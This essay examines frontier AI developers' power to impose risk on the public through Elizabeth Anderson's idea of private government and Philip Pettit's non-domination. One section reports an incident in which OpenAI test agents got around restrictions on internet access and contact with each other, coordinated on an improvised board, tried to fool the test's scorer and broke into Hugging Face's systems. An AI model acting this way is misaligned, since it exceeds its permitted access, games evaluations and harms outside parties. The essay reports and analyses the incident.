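# Private government and non-domination: two critiques of AI companies' power to put the public at risk

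## What AI companies decide for people who have no say

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), train the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The people who run these companies decide how capable a system to build, how thoroughly to test it and how much danger to accept. If they get these decisions wrong, some of the harm will fall on people who have never dealt with them. Political philosophers objected to this kind of power long before language models existed, and two of their objections bear directly on frontier developers. One treats a company as a private government, and the other starts from an idea of freedom called non-domination. Both objections apply even to a company that behaves well.

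### The decisions

A developer first chooses what to train. OpenAI, for instance, has set itself the goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This system would work under human supervision to advance the science behind AI models, which would make repeated rounds of improvement possible. If it works, it will affect far more people than OpenAI's customers.

AI companies also decide how much to test their systems. When CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* appeared in November 2025, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial AI developers to test for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves. Anthropic has a team that tests what damage each new version of Claude could do, with special attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and most of its large competitors have similar teams.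 Anthropic also publishes its own assessment of how much catastrophic risk its systems pose. The assessment is more than a hundred pages long, and Anthropic redacted at least one appendix before publishing it.

Developers decide how much risk is acceptable, since test results do not settle it. They do this in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds such as "High" and "Critical" and requires stronger safeguards as a model crosses them.

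OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows such a framework in use. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra had become the first to reach that level. In the same post it judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. Among other evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests in tests where people or programs try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model itself. OpenAI has further safeguards, including automated filters and monitoring,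 and the combination may well be good enough. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran the tests, designed the safeguards and decided that they were sufficient.

Deciding whether to release a model also takes judgement. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict. Developers also decide when to pause training. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it later decided for itself when the largest run could go ahead.

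Some developers also build a public purpose into their legal form. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Anthropic is one, as its legal name, "Anthropic, PBC", indicates (Anthropic, 2026).

Governments have some power over these choices. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, told prospective investors that the US government can shut down the company's business, or at least the part they were paying for. The European Union has legislated on AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, points out that governments elsewhere have held back for fear of losing a competitive advantage. It also notes how far the work has moved into private hands, with industry releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index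 tracked in 2022. The power to close a company down is a real but blunt check, and until a government uses it, the developer still makes the everyday choices about testing and release.

### Employees, customers and the exposed public

People have very different relationships with a frontier developer. Its employees have contracts, salaries and some knowledge of what happens inside the company. They can leave, and if they object they can at least expect a hearing. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) describes how the resignation brought fears of extinction into general conversation. One of the researcher's colleagues joined in and put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 per cent.

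Customers can put pressure on an AI company by withholding money. Anthropic told investors that many of its customers have no long-term contract and can reduce or end their spending at any time. Its five biggest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the period it reported, so they have good reason to expect Anthropic to listen to them.

The exposed public is everyone who bears the risk of a developer's decisions but does not work for, buy from or own the company. They have no contract with it and supply nothing it would miss. Someone who has never used Claude has no subscription to cancel in protest, and cancelling one would leave her at the same risk. Employees and customers who leave are in the same position. The researcher who resigned from Anthropic still bears the risk of its decisions.

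The public has some recourse. People can vote for legislators who promise to regulate AI, and Anthropic acknowledges that they could sue it over harm its models cause. But lawsuits mostly come after the injury, which is a serious weakness when the injury is large. The worst outcomes that AI companies discuss would leave no one to bring a lawsuit.

### The warning in Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering, its first sale of shares on the stock market. A company that sells shares this way must tell investors what could go wrong, and Anthropic's list is unusually long. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for the same section in the prospectus of Meta, the owner of Facebook.

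Most of the risks listed in Anthropic's prospectus are ordinary business risks, such as chip supply, competition and the loss of key staff. The exception is Anthropic's warning, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, that sufficiently advanced AI systems "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies do not develop and deploy them responsibly. Anthropic added that it works to reduce such risks but that "there can be no assurance" of success. It also defines its "Company Purpose" in the prospectus as developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, but does not promise to achieve it.

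Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warnings that its models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, and that AI systems could take harmful actions at scale with no human involved.

The prospectus suggests that Anthropic regards a catastrophe as possible and intends to carry on, but it is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Lawyers have every reason to list whatever might later give a disappointed shareholder grounds to complain, and Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. David Hsu of the Wharton School, quoted in the same article, called the matter "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences" and not an ordinary technology risk.

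Anthropic wrote its prospectus to inform investors, so it describes a safety failure as a risk to its brand, business and financial results. An investor who finds the risk too high can decline to buy shares, even if Anthropic's share structure gives her little say once she has bought them. Members of the public who would be exposed to such a failure can read the same prospectus, but Anthropic is not offering them a similar choice.

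### The break-in at Hugging Face

The prospectus describes harm that might happen. Three months earlier a smaller harm did happen, to outsiders, in the course of a safety test.

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack, and it had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would show their full ability. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves using software tools. OpenAI meant to keep them away from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised board and that about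 700 of them joined the attack. No one had told them to do this, and the attack grew out of attempts to fool the program that scored the test.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents obtained credentials and limited internal data from Hugging Face and copied four of its private code repositories. They also used accounts belonging to people on other services, four accounts on four services according to an update to the first public notice, OpenAI (2026). OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or on its products. The damage outside OpenAI therefore fell on people because of what they happened to store online, whether or not they had ever bought anything from the company.

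Hugging Face is an imperfect stand-in for the public at risk. Its security team detected and stopped the attack, and it announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked its own models to the attack. OpenAI then gave the company access to a programme for cyber defenders and published a friendly statement from its chief executive. The holders of the four accounts had no comparable standing. The harm was also modest compared with any harm described in Anthropic's prospectus. The incident is more useful as a record of who was deciding what.

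That record begins in late May, when an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alarm led staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to a hacking test, but the employees on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents were on the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have brought a quicker response. Hugging Face had no part in any of these decisions and no way of knowing that OpenAI faced them.

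OpenAI's response was serious and expensive. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in training the latest models intended for release, along with new monitoring that uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The preliminary evidence about Astra was a second reason for slowing down. Fortune (2026) reported that the largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI wrote those requirements itself, and in July it said it would submit its review of the incident to its own safety committees once it was complete. It has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

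Three outside researchers were allowed to examine the incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI and had over a thousand transcripts of what the agents had done. The transcripts were so long that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They also acknowledge that they knew a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their choices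 in drafting. Their remit excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident and its plans for putting things right, on which the next company in Hugging Face's position would most want an independent opinion.

### "No one"

In a November 2025 interview for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making these decisions. When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He gave this as a reason for regulation, which he has long supported.

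His candour does not prove that anything is wrong. Nobody elects the head of a chemical company either, and most people accept that, partly because someone else limits what the company may release into a river. Whether frontier developers are different, and what would have to change if they are, depends on exactly what makes unelected power over other people's safety objectionable.

The first critique builds on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's idea of private government, which is authority over people who have no standing to know how it is used, question its use or share in decisions about it. Anderson was writing about employers' authority over workers. The critique extends her idea to frontier developers on the grounds that they decide questions of public safety without being accountable to the public.

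The second critique comes from republican political thought, which long predates the American party. In this tradition, a person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere in her choices and she does not control that power. On this view, a careful company leaves the public it puts at risk no freer than a careless one would, as long as it can stop being careful whenever it chooses.

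Frontier developers can point to limits they have placed on themselves through safety frameworks, corporate purposes and voluntary pauses. OpenAI has already said it will revise the framework under which it judged Astra safe to release. Can a limit that a company writes, interprets and may rewrite answer either critique, or does the public still have to hope that the company keeps choosing well?

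## When a company counts as a private government

Anderson's idea of private government has to be extended somewhat to cover people who have never worked for the company. She presented the idea in two 2015 lectures at Princeton University, *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government*, which became the book *Private Government* in 2017.

Anderson opens the second lecture by describing the ordinary American workplace as a political regime, without at first saying that it is a workplace. Almost everyone in the regime has a superior whom they must obey. Superiors can change their orders without notice, and the people below them can neither elect nor remove them. The regime owns all the equipment, plans production centrally, watches its subjects and may punish them for their politics. It cannot imprison anyone, so its usual punishment is exile. Anderson then explains that the dictator is the chief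 executive and exile is dismissal.

### Orders and privacy

Anderson intends her comparison of companies to governments to be provocative, but it rests on a careful definition. She says a government exists wherever some people have authority to give others orders, backed by sanctions, in at least one domain of life. The state is only one example. In early modern England, guilds ran their own courts, which fined and jailed members for breaking rules on prices, and people spoke literally of masters governing their servants.

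In the phrase "private government", a matter is private from you if it is none of your business. That is the case if you have no right to know about it, if your interests don't count in deciding it, or if you have no right to help decide it or to hold those who do to account. The same matter can therefore be private from one person and public to another. A club can keep its finances from strangers, for example, but its members expect to see the accounts and to hold the officers responsible for them. Because "private" here does not mean "outside the state", a state can also be private if its rulers treat affairs of state as their own business.

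A person lives under private government when someone can give her orders and punish her for disobeying and treats the orders and the reasons for them as none of her business. Anderson adds that this is a matter of degree, because laws, social norms and other pressures can limit what the authority does.

Most American employers meet both conditions. They may dismiss a worker for any reason or none unless a specific law forbids it, and that gives them power over workers' lives outside work as well. In the early twentieth century, the Ford Motor Company sent inspectors unannounced to its workers' homes, and a worker qualified for pay of five dollars a day only if he kept a clean house and did not drink. More recently, Pennsylvania State University threatened to charge employees $100 a month if they refused to answer a health survey that asked about their sexual conduct. Only about half of American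 workers have even partial legal protection for what they say off duty.

Ronald Coase, who founded the economic theory of the firm, explained that firms need bosses because renegotiating a contract every time circumstances change costs more than hiring people and telling them what to do. Anderson accepts this but points out that it does not explain why an employer should have any say over a worker's Facebook posts. That power comes from the default terms the law writes into the employment contract, which very few workers negotiate.

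She also concedes that competition and decency keep most employers from using all their power. But she objects to what employers are entitled to do, so an employer's consideration doesn't answer her objection, just as a master's kindness doesn't answer the objection to slavery.

### Hale, Berle and Means, and Dahl

Anderson was reviving an older argument. In 1923, the American lawyer and economist Robert Hale argued that private owners coerce people with the help of the law. A hungry man may not take bread from a shop, because the law protects the shopkeeper's property. To get money for bread, he has to accept the terms of someone who owns something, usually an employer. The employer doesn't need to threaten him, because he is already under threat from the law if he takes the bread. Hale therefore found coercion even where nobody gives a direct order, although the hungry man still has to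 meet someone else's terms.

Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), showed that shareholders in the largest American companies were so numerous and scattered that they had lost control to managers who owned very little of the stock. This made it hard to defend managers' power as an owner's right to run his own affairs. Berle and Means thought the community could now demand that large corporations serve all of society, so their argument also covers people outside the company.

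The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985) that if democracy is justified in governing a state, it is also justified in governing a business. Philosophers call this the parallel-case argument. González-Ricoy (2014), in *Firms, States, and Democracy*, applied it to two familiar objections, that employees lack the expertise to run a firm and that only those who supply the capital should have a say. Most people would reject both as reasons for taking the vote away from citizens. Members of the public are most likely to hear the objection about expertise when they ask for a say over AI, and they can give the same answer, since voters who do not understand reactor design can still elect a government that appoints people who do.

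### Powers that come from the state

A business corporation is a legal person separate from its shareholders, and it exists because the state grants it that status. The corporation itself owns the buildings, the computers and the patents. In *Beyond Public and Private* (2013), the political scientist David Ciepley uses these points to argue against a defence companies can make of their power, that owners may do as they like with their property and managers simply act for them. In *Privatizing Sovereignty, Socializing Property*, he remarks that abstract legal entities, not human capitalists, now own most of the means of production.

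Along with a name, the state grants a corporation legal protections and powers. A shareholder cannot withdraw her portion of the company's assets when she likes, and her personal creditors cannot seize them, so the corporation can outlast everyone who invested in it. If it does more damage than it can pay for, its shareholders lose only what they put in. The law also gives the board its authority to govern inside the company. Ciepley calls corporations "franchise governments" because private people organise and finance them but use powers that come from the state.

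The history supports him. González-Ricoy (2021) explains in *Little Republics* that early corporations, such as the English East India Company, and modern constitutional republics both took the medieval chartered town as their model. Those corporations could pass regulations, judge disputes, imprison people and wage war.

Limited liability is the most important of these grants for the public exposed to the risk. If a frontier developer caused a disaster that cost more than the company was worth, the victims would bear the rest of the loss, under a rule the state adopted to encourage investment. That gives the public a good reason to attach conditions to the privilege. It also makes private ownership a poor reason for the company to refuse to say what it is doing.

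Ciepley's argument helps to explain who may set conditions on a company, but it does not show that the company governs the outsiders it endangers. The East India Company did collect taxes from outsiders and judge them in court, but a modern company's legal status gives its board no authority over anyone outside it. A partnership of rich people with no corporate status could train the same model and endanger just as many people.

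### The grocer's customer

The standard objection to Anderson is that workers can leave. In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that a firm has no authority. They compared a manager telling an employee to type one letter instead of filing another to a shopper telling a grocer to sell her tuna instead of bread. On their view, either side can punish the other only by ending their dealings, which it can do at any time, or by suing.

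Anderson replies that this is like denying that Mussolini was a dictator because Italians could emigrate. A worker who quits has not dismissed her boss, who keeps his position and gives orders to her replacement. She may well suffer more than he does, since workers who resign usually cannot claim unemployment insurance. The grocer is also independent of the shopper once the tuna is sold, but a worker has to go wherever her labour goes. González-Ricoy notes a related point made by some economists, that a grocer has a thousand customers while an employee has one job.

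Being able to choose among employers does not remove the problem either, if nearly all of them have the same powers. Anderson compares this with coverture, the old English common law rule under which a wife lost her property and the right to make contracts. If the law had kept coverture but allowed divorce on demand, a few women would have escaped, but husbands in general would still have held almost all the power.

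Landemore and Ferreras (2016) argue in *In Defense of Workplace Democracy* that if firms and states are comparable organisations, the case for democracy in one is a case for democracy in the other. They defend the analogy against the main objections, including that workers join and leave freely. Anderson points out that citizens of one European Union country may settle in another, yet the governments of those countries have kept their authority. Nobody proposes to take away these citizens' votes because they are free to leave.

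These replies succeed for employees, but Alchian and Demsetz's description still fits many customers, who can take their money elsewhere. Both the objection and the replies barely apply to the exposed public, because a person who never entered a relationship with a company cannot leave one. That might make her situation worse than an employee's, or it might mean that she is not under anyone's government at all.

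### An external cost or a form of rule

In Anderson's account, people under a private government receive orders. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but OpenAI did not give the company orders or threaten to punish it for disobedience. González-Ricoy defines authority as the ability to issue commands that people generally follow. By this definition and Anderson's, a frontier developer does not govern the public it puts at risk. Anyone who wants to extend the critique to the public has to show that power over people's safety is enough like rule to raise the same objection.

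Economists would more simply call this relation an external cost, one that falls on people outside the deal that produced it. For example, a steel mill and its customers agree on a price, but the smoke harms the neighbours. The usual remedies are to tax the smoke, cap it or make the mill liable for the damage, and none of them requires a theory of government. A Project Syndicate commentary (2024) described AI in much this way, predicting that the returns would stay private while the public bore any future costs. California's governor had just vetoed a bill that would have imposed this kind of liability on AI developers for "critical harm", such as damage of at least $500 million.

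This account also keeps the definition of "government" from being too broad. If exposing people to risk counted as governing them, every driver would govern the pedestrians on his street.

The argument that frontier developers do rule begins with their safety frameworks. A mill produces smoke as a by-product of making steel, whereas OpenAI decided how much danger was acceptable when it wrote its Critical threshold and then judged Astra's safeguards good enough. That decision applied to everyone, including people who would have set a different limit. Public agencies normally make such decisions about drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors.

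States often govern without giving orders. When a government decides how high to build a sea wall, it doesn't order the people who live behind the wall to do anything, but they would still call this a government decision and expect to hear the reasons. So the absence of orders doesn't by itself show that a company isn't governing. But the example supports the critique less than it seems to, because the people behind the wall already pay taxes to the government that builds it and can vote it out. If a landowner built the wall on his own beach and made it too low, his neighbours might sue him, but few of them would say that he governed them.

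The lack of an exit doesn't distinguish AI from pollution either. Someone who lives beside a mill can pay to move away, but no one can move away from global warming. Yet most people who want oil companies to pay for warming don't think of themselves as the companies' subjects.

González-Ricoy considers four features that critics say distinguish a state's authority from an employer's: the use of force, the difficulty of leaving, the range of interests affected, and the absence of a higher authority that can overrule it. He was comparing two bodies that give orders, but the list is also useful for considering a member of the public who takes no orders from an AI company. A frontier developer is unlike a government in two of these respects, because it is not allowed to use force on her and the state can overrule it. But it is harder to escape than any employer and most states. It may affect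 very little in her daily life, though it could kill her in the worst case that developers themselves describe.

The claim that outsiders have no standing to ask why is stronger, and Anderson's own work supports it. In her first lecture, she distinguishes three kinds of hierarchy. In a hierarchy of authority, superiors give orders, and in a hierarchy of esteem, they expect deference. In a hierarchy of standing, some people's interests count, while everyone is free to neglect the interests of the rest. She says the three usually occur together, but a company can disregard strangers' safety without telling them what to do. Even if the company gives great weight to their interests, they lack standing if they have no way to insist that it do so.

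Pollution law suggests how people can gain this kind of standing. Under the Clean Water Act, an American plant needs a permit to discharge waste into a river. Members of the public can comment on the draft permit, read the plant's discharge reports and sue the plant if it exceeds the limits. They gained a right to know, a hearing and a way to hold the plant to account, which is what Anderson means by making something public. They did not first have to prove that the plant governed them. So one can describe a danger as an external cost and still say that a company has wrongly kept the decision about it private.

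It is hard to explain why a company's decision to put the public at risk is other people's business. The workers Anderson describes have a claim to ask about their employer's decisions because they must obey its orders. Political theorists call the democratic version of this idea the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone who is subject to an authority. The principle doesn't cover members of the public who are exposed to a company's risks but don't have to obey its orders.

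Dahl proposed a broader principle in *After the Revolution?* (1970), that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. The thought behind it seems to apply not only to governments but to anyone whose decisions affect a great many people. Taken literally, though, the principle covers far too much. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a woman choosing a husband from four suitors. Her choice will change all their lives, but that doesn't entitle any of them to a vote on it.

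A defensible version of the extended critique would cover only serious threats to something people have a right to, such as their safety, and only when they have not agreed to the risk. Catastrophic risk from AI meets those conditions if it is real, and Anthropic's prospectus treats it as possible. But the critique then depends on an estimate of how dangerous AI is, unlike Anderson's argument about workers, since an employer can be a private government even if the job is safe.

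### Employees, users and bystanders

The idea of private government fits some of the people a frontier developer affects much better than others.

| | Employee | User | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Open-ended, for most of the working day | Rules on how to use the product | None |
| Sanctions | Worse tasks, lower pay, dismissal | Loss of access | None |
| Leaving | Possible, at the cost of a job | Possible, sometimes at the cost of stored work | Impossible |
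| Fit with Anderson's definition | Close | Partial | Private, but not a government |

Anderson's account of private government fits a company's employees best, although researchers at frontier developers are not the workers she was most worried about. She makes an exception for senior managers and the few stars who can dictate their own terms, which includes some AI researchers. Researchers in California also benefit from a state law against noncompete clauses. A researcher who dislikes how one company treats risk can move to another, but she will probably find a similar arrangement there. Anderson's proposals for protecting workers could still help the public indirectly, because employees often know about a danger long before outsiders do and are more likely to speak up if they cannot lose their jobs for it.

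Users accept terms of service, which set rules that the company can enforce by closing their accounts. For most users, losing an account affects only a narrow part of life, and they can normally switch to a competitor if they are dissatisfied, so Alchian and Demsetz's shopper is a fairly good model for them. The model fits less well the more they depend on a particular system for their work. Singer (2017), in *Book Review*, raised a similar difficulty about Anderson's book, asking whether the gig economy might need new concepts. A delivery rider who takes jobs through an app is formally something like a user, although the app may direct much of his day.

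Anderson's account of privacy fits bystanders, since a frontier developer can treat their safety as its own business. Her account of government does not fit them, because the developer gives them no orders and has no authority to give any. The developer rules them only in a metaphorical sense. The literal complaint, which is serious enough on its own, is that it keeps private a decision that ought to be public.

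### Stanger's constitution

In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, a September 2026 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the political scientist Allison Stanger argues that a few companies are writing a constitution for American life without asking citizens. The same firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure and changes the rules for using it whenever it likes. She says such a system is authoritarian whatever the intentions of the people who run it, and that those who live inside it have "no exit and no voice".

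Some of this is overstated. Stanger mentions a frontier developer that has promised to buy $250 billion of services from a single cloud provider, so developers do not always own the infrastructure they use. Users can also leave. Her more precise complaint is that they cannot take with them the history and corrections that make a system useful to them. This makes switching harder, but still far easier than emigrating.

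Her main remedy for this is to let users move their accumulated data between companies, as they can move a phone number, because "a person who can leave is a citizen". Anderson's remark about Mussolini applies here too. Italians who were free to emigrate were still not citizens of a democracy, because citizenship includes a say in how the place is run. Portable data would also not help bystanders, who have no data to move and would be just as exposed if they did.

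Stanger wants civil society to build an alternative in which public libraries and similar institutions host small AI systems, each with a limited purpose and an expiry date. A county historical society, for example, might run one on its own records, and its board would decide whether to renew it. She estimates that a founding group of 100 to 150 institutions would cost up to $1.5 billion over three years. People who used these systems would have more control over them, but OpenAI could still train its next model as before, and the danger to everyone else would not change.

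Bystanders enter Stanger's argument with Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release its most capable model to the public. The company instead offered it to about fifty vetted partners. Stanger accepts that this may have been the responsible choice, but objects that a single firm made it without public deliberation and without having to answer to anyone. Neither users nor bystanders had a right to be heard, and the case shows that their interests can conflict. Withholding the model denied would-be users a powerful product but, if Anthropic's judgement was sound, made bystanders safer.

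Stanger does not assume that government involvement solves this. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to thirty days of early access to certain models. The National Security Agency chooses the models by a classified process, and the government will not publish the detailed rules. Anderson treats privacy as relative to persons, and under this scheme the companies' decisions are open to some officials but still private to everyone else.

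Stanger's best example of giving the exposed public a say comes from Taiwan. In 2024, after fake investment advertisements flooded online platforms, the government used a text-message lottery to recruit 447 people, chosen to reflect the make-up of the population, and asked them how platforms should respond. Support for forcing companies to reveal how their algorithms work fell by 27.5 points during the discussion, while nearly nine in ten participants favoured making platforms detect and label AI-generated content. Within months the government put the group's concerns into an anti-fraud law. The participants did not have to be anyone's customers, and the platforms could not simply ignore the result. But advertising fraud was already visible, and the government knew what it wanted to ask. A panel on the next frontier model would first have to learn from the company, or from a law, what there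 was to decide.

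## Freedom as non-domination

The republican objection to unchecked power, unlike Anderson's, applies even when no one gives orders. It rests on an idea of freedom that the historian Quentin Skinner traced from ancient Rome into early modern Europe, and that the philosopher Philip Pettit made the basis of a contemporary political theory.

### The slave of a kindly master

The standard example is a slave whose master is kind. The law lets the master treat the slave more or less as he pleases, but the master leaves him alone to spend his days much as he wishes. The Romans called a master *dominus* and his relationship to a slave *dominatio*. Pettit (2024) explains in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that they thought even a kindly master's slave was unfree.

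Isaiah Berlin's lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", the best-known modern discussion of freedom, leads to a different answer. On the conception Berlin favoured, people are free to the extent that others do not interfere with them. Nobody interferes with this slave, so he has a good deal of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that, on this view, he is also freer than a cruel master's slaves, and becomes freer still if he learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side. Learning to please his master certainly makes him better off, but it seems wrong to say that it makes him freer.

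Berlin himself rejected a similar conclusion, that a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. This would follow from Thomas Hobbes's view that an obstacle makes you unfree only if it stops you doing something you want to do. Berlin concluded that a person is free only if all her options are open, including those she doesn't want to take. Pettit adds that open options are not enough if someone else can close them at his own discretion. If a prisoner can't free himself by changing his own wishes, a slave probably can't free himself by influencing his master's wishes either.

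Republicans apply the same reasoning to nations. England governed its American colonies lightly, but Joseph Priestley argued in 1769 that the colonists were still in servitude, because if England could make them pay one penny, it could also make them pay their last.

The philosopher Jonah Goldwater defends freedom as non-interference by arguing that the supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do in fact involve interference. This is plausible for the slave, since the law would presumably force him back if he walked away. Other liberals say that the slave's problem is a lack of security, because his master might turn cruel, and that a theory of non-interference can account for that probability. Pettit answers that a reliably kind master offers security but is still a master. Republicans want to reduce the master's power, not improve his character. Frederick Douglass, who had been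 a slave, wrote that he hated slavery itself and "not its mere incidents".

### What makes power dominating

In 1996, Pettit gave what Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, considers his clearest definition of domination. It has three conditions: one party can interfere with another, it can do so at will and with impunity, and the interference affects choices that the other is otherwise in a position to make.

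Interference here means removing, replacing or misrepresenting one of a person's options, more or less intentionally. Suppose a worker wants to speak at a public meeting. His employer could remove that option by locking him in the office, replace it with a worse one (speaking and losing his job) by threatening to dismiss him, or misrepresent it by lying to him about the date. A stranger who takes your favourite seat on the train without knowing that you wanted it spoils your plan but does not interfere with you, because he did not spoil it intentionally.

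If the employer can do any of these things without needing permission or running much risk, she dominates the worker even if she never does them. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, adds that the employer must know she has the power, because people cannot use a power they are unaware of. The worker doesn't need to know, and may find out years later that she could have dismissed him for what he said and realise that he was less free than he had thought.

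An employer's tolerance does not make a worker free, because the worker depends on the employer remaining tolerant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination*, Pettit held in 2012 that domination continues unless external checks remove the option of interfering, replace it or put it "cognitively off the menu". The only internal restraint he accepted was one that disables a person in the way a deep-seated neurosis does, which excludes moral conviction. A master who comes to believe that whipping is wrong is still able to whip his slave, who depends on him not changing his mind.

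A master's phobia could reduce his domination of a slave more than his conscience could, odd as that seems, because a phobia takes away his ability to interfere, whereas a conscience only guides how he uses it. Pettit's 2024 account makes this distinction less sharp. Pettit says there that a person's ability to interfere varies with how psychologically congenial he finds interfering, so a master with a strong revulsion against cruelty may dominate his slave somewhat less than a callous one does. But he still dominates the slave as long as he could bring himself to act.

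External checks can include social norms as well as laws. Pettit accepts that these norms, or the prospect of being slighted or ostracised, may be enough to keep richer people from using some of their powers. These restraints count as external because other people impose them, so a powerful person cannot escape them just by changing his mind.

One person can also interfere with another without dominating her. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only with twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When she asks for it that evening and Bob refuses, he interferes with her choice, but on her instructions. Republicans hope that citizens can have roughly this relationship to their laws.

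Some critics think the theory implies that domination is everywhere, because strong people could overpower weak ones and a nurse could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. Pettit has accepted that, in a state of nature, all mothers dominate their children, whether or not they are caring. But a nurse who would go to prison for harming a patient cannot harm him with impunity, so a law against neglect reduces her domination of him without making her any less capable or kind.

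Melvin Rogers objects, from the opposite direction, that republicans pay too little attention to the character of the powerful. He studies nineteenth-century black American writers such as Martin Delany and Maria Stewart, who wanted white Americans to change both the law and how they valued black people. Their demands are a good reason to think that domination was not the only wrong black Americans suffered. They do not show that a change in white Americans' attitudes would have been enough, and Rogers does not claim that it would.

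### Three accounts of arbitrary power

Republicans traditionally call dominating power "arbitrary", meaning that it lacks the right kind of check. Such power need not be random, since a slave's ability to predict his master's behaviour makes him no freer. Republicans disagree about which kind of check is the right one.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit treated power as arbitrary unless something forces it to track the interests of the people it affects, as those people would describe them. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he said that these people must control the power. The political theorist Frank Lovett argued in 2010 for a less demanding condition, under which power is not arbitrary if effective rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it and everyone concerned knows what they are.

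The table compares the three accounts using the example of a landlord who owns every house in a village and whose tenants cannot afford to move away. It shows whether he dominates them, according to each account, under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Tracking interests (Pettit 1997) | Control (Pettit 2012) | Known rules (Lovett 2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord may evict anyone, though he never has | Domination | Domination | Domination |
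| He writes eviction rules to suit himself, and independent judges hold him to them | Domination | Domination | No domination |
| A distant ministry makes him follow published rules that serve the tenants' stated interests, but the tenants have no influence over it | No domination | Domination | No domination |
| The tenants share control over the rules, and independent judges enforce them | No domination | No domination | No domination |

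The second arrangement is a small version of one of Lovett's own cases, in which a dominant group agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The tenants do benefit, because they can now tell what will get them evicted and avoid it. But Lovett's account has a consequence that many people will find hard to accept. He has said that racial segregation in the American South and apartheid in South Africa might have ceased to be dominating if officials had kept strictly to explicit rules, though he would still have called them oppressive.

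Another philosopher, Christopher McCammon, offers a way to accept part of Lovett's point. A person with unchecked power is isolated, in that he only has to consult his own view of what he should do. Enforceable rules end this isolation for an individual landlord. But if landlords as a group write the rules without listening to tenants, the group is as isolated as the individual was, and the tenants are dominated by several landlords instead of one.

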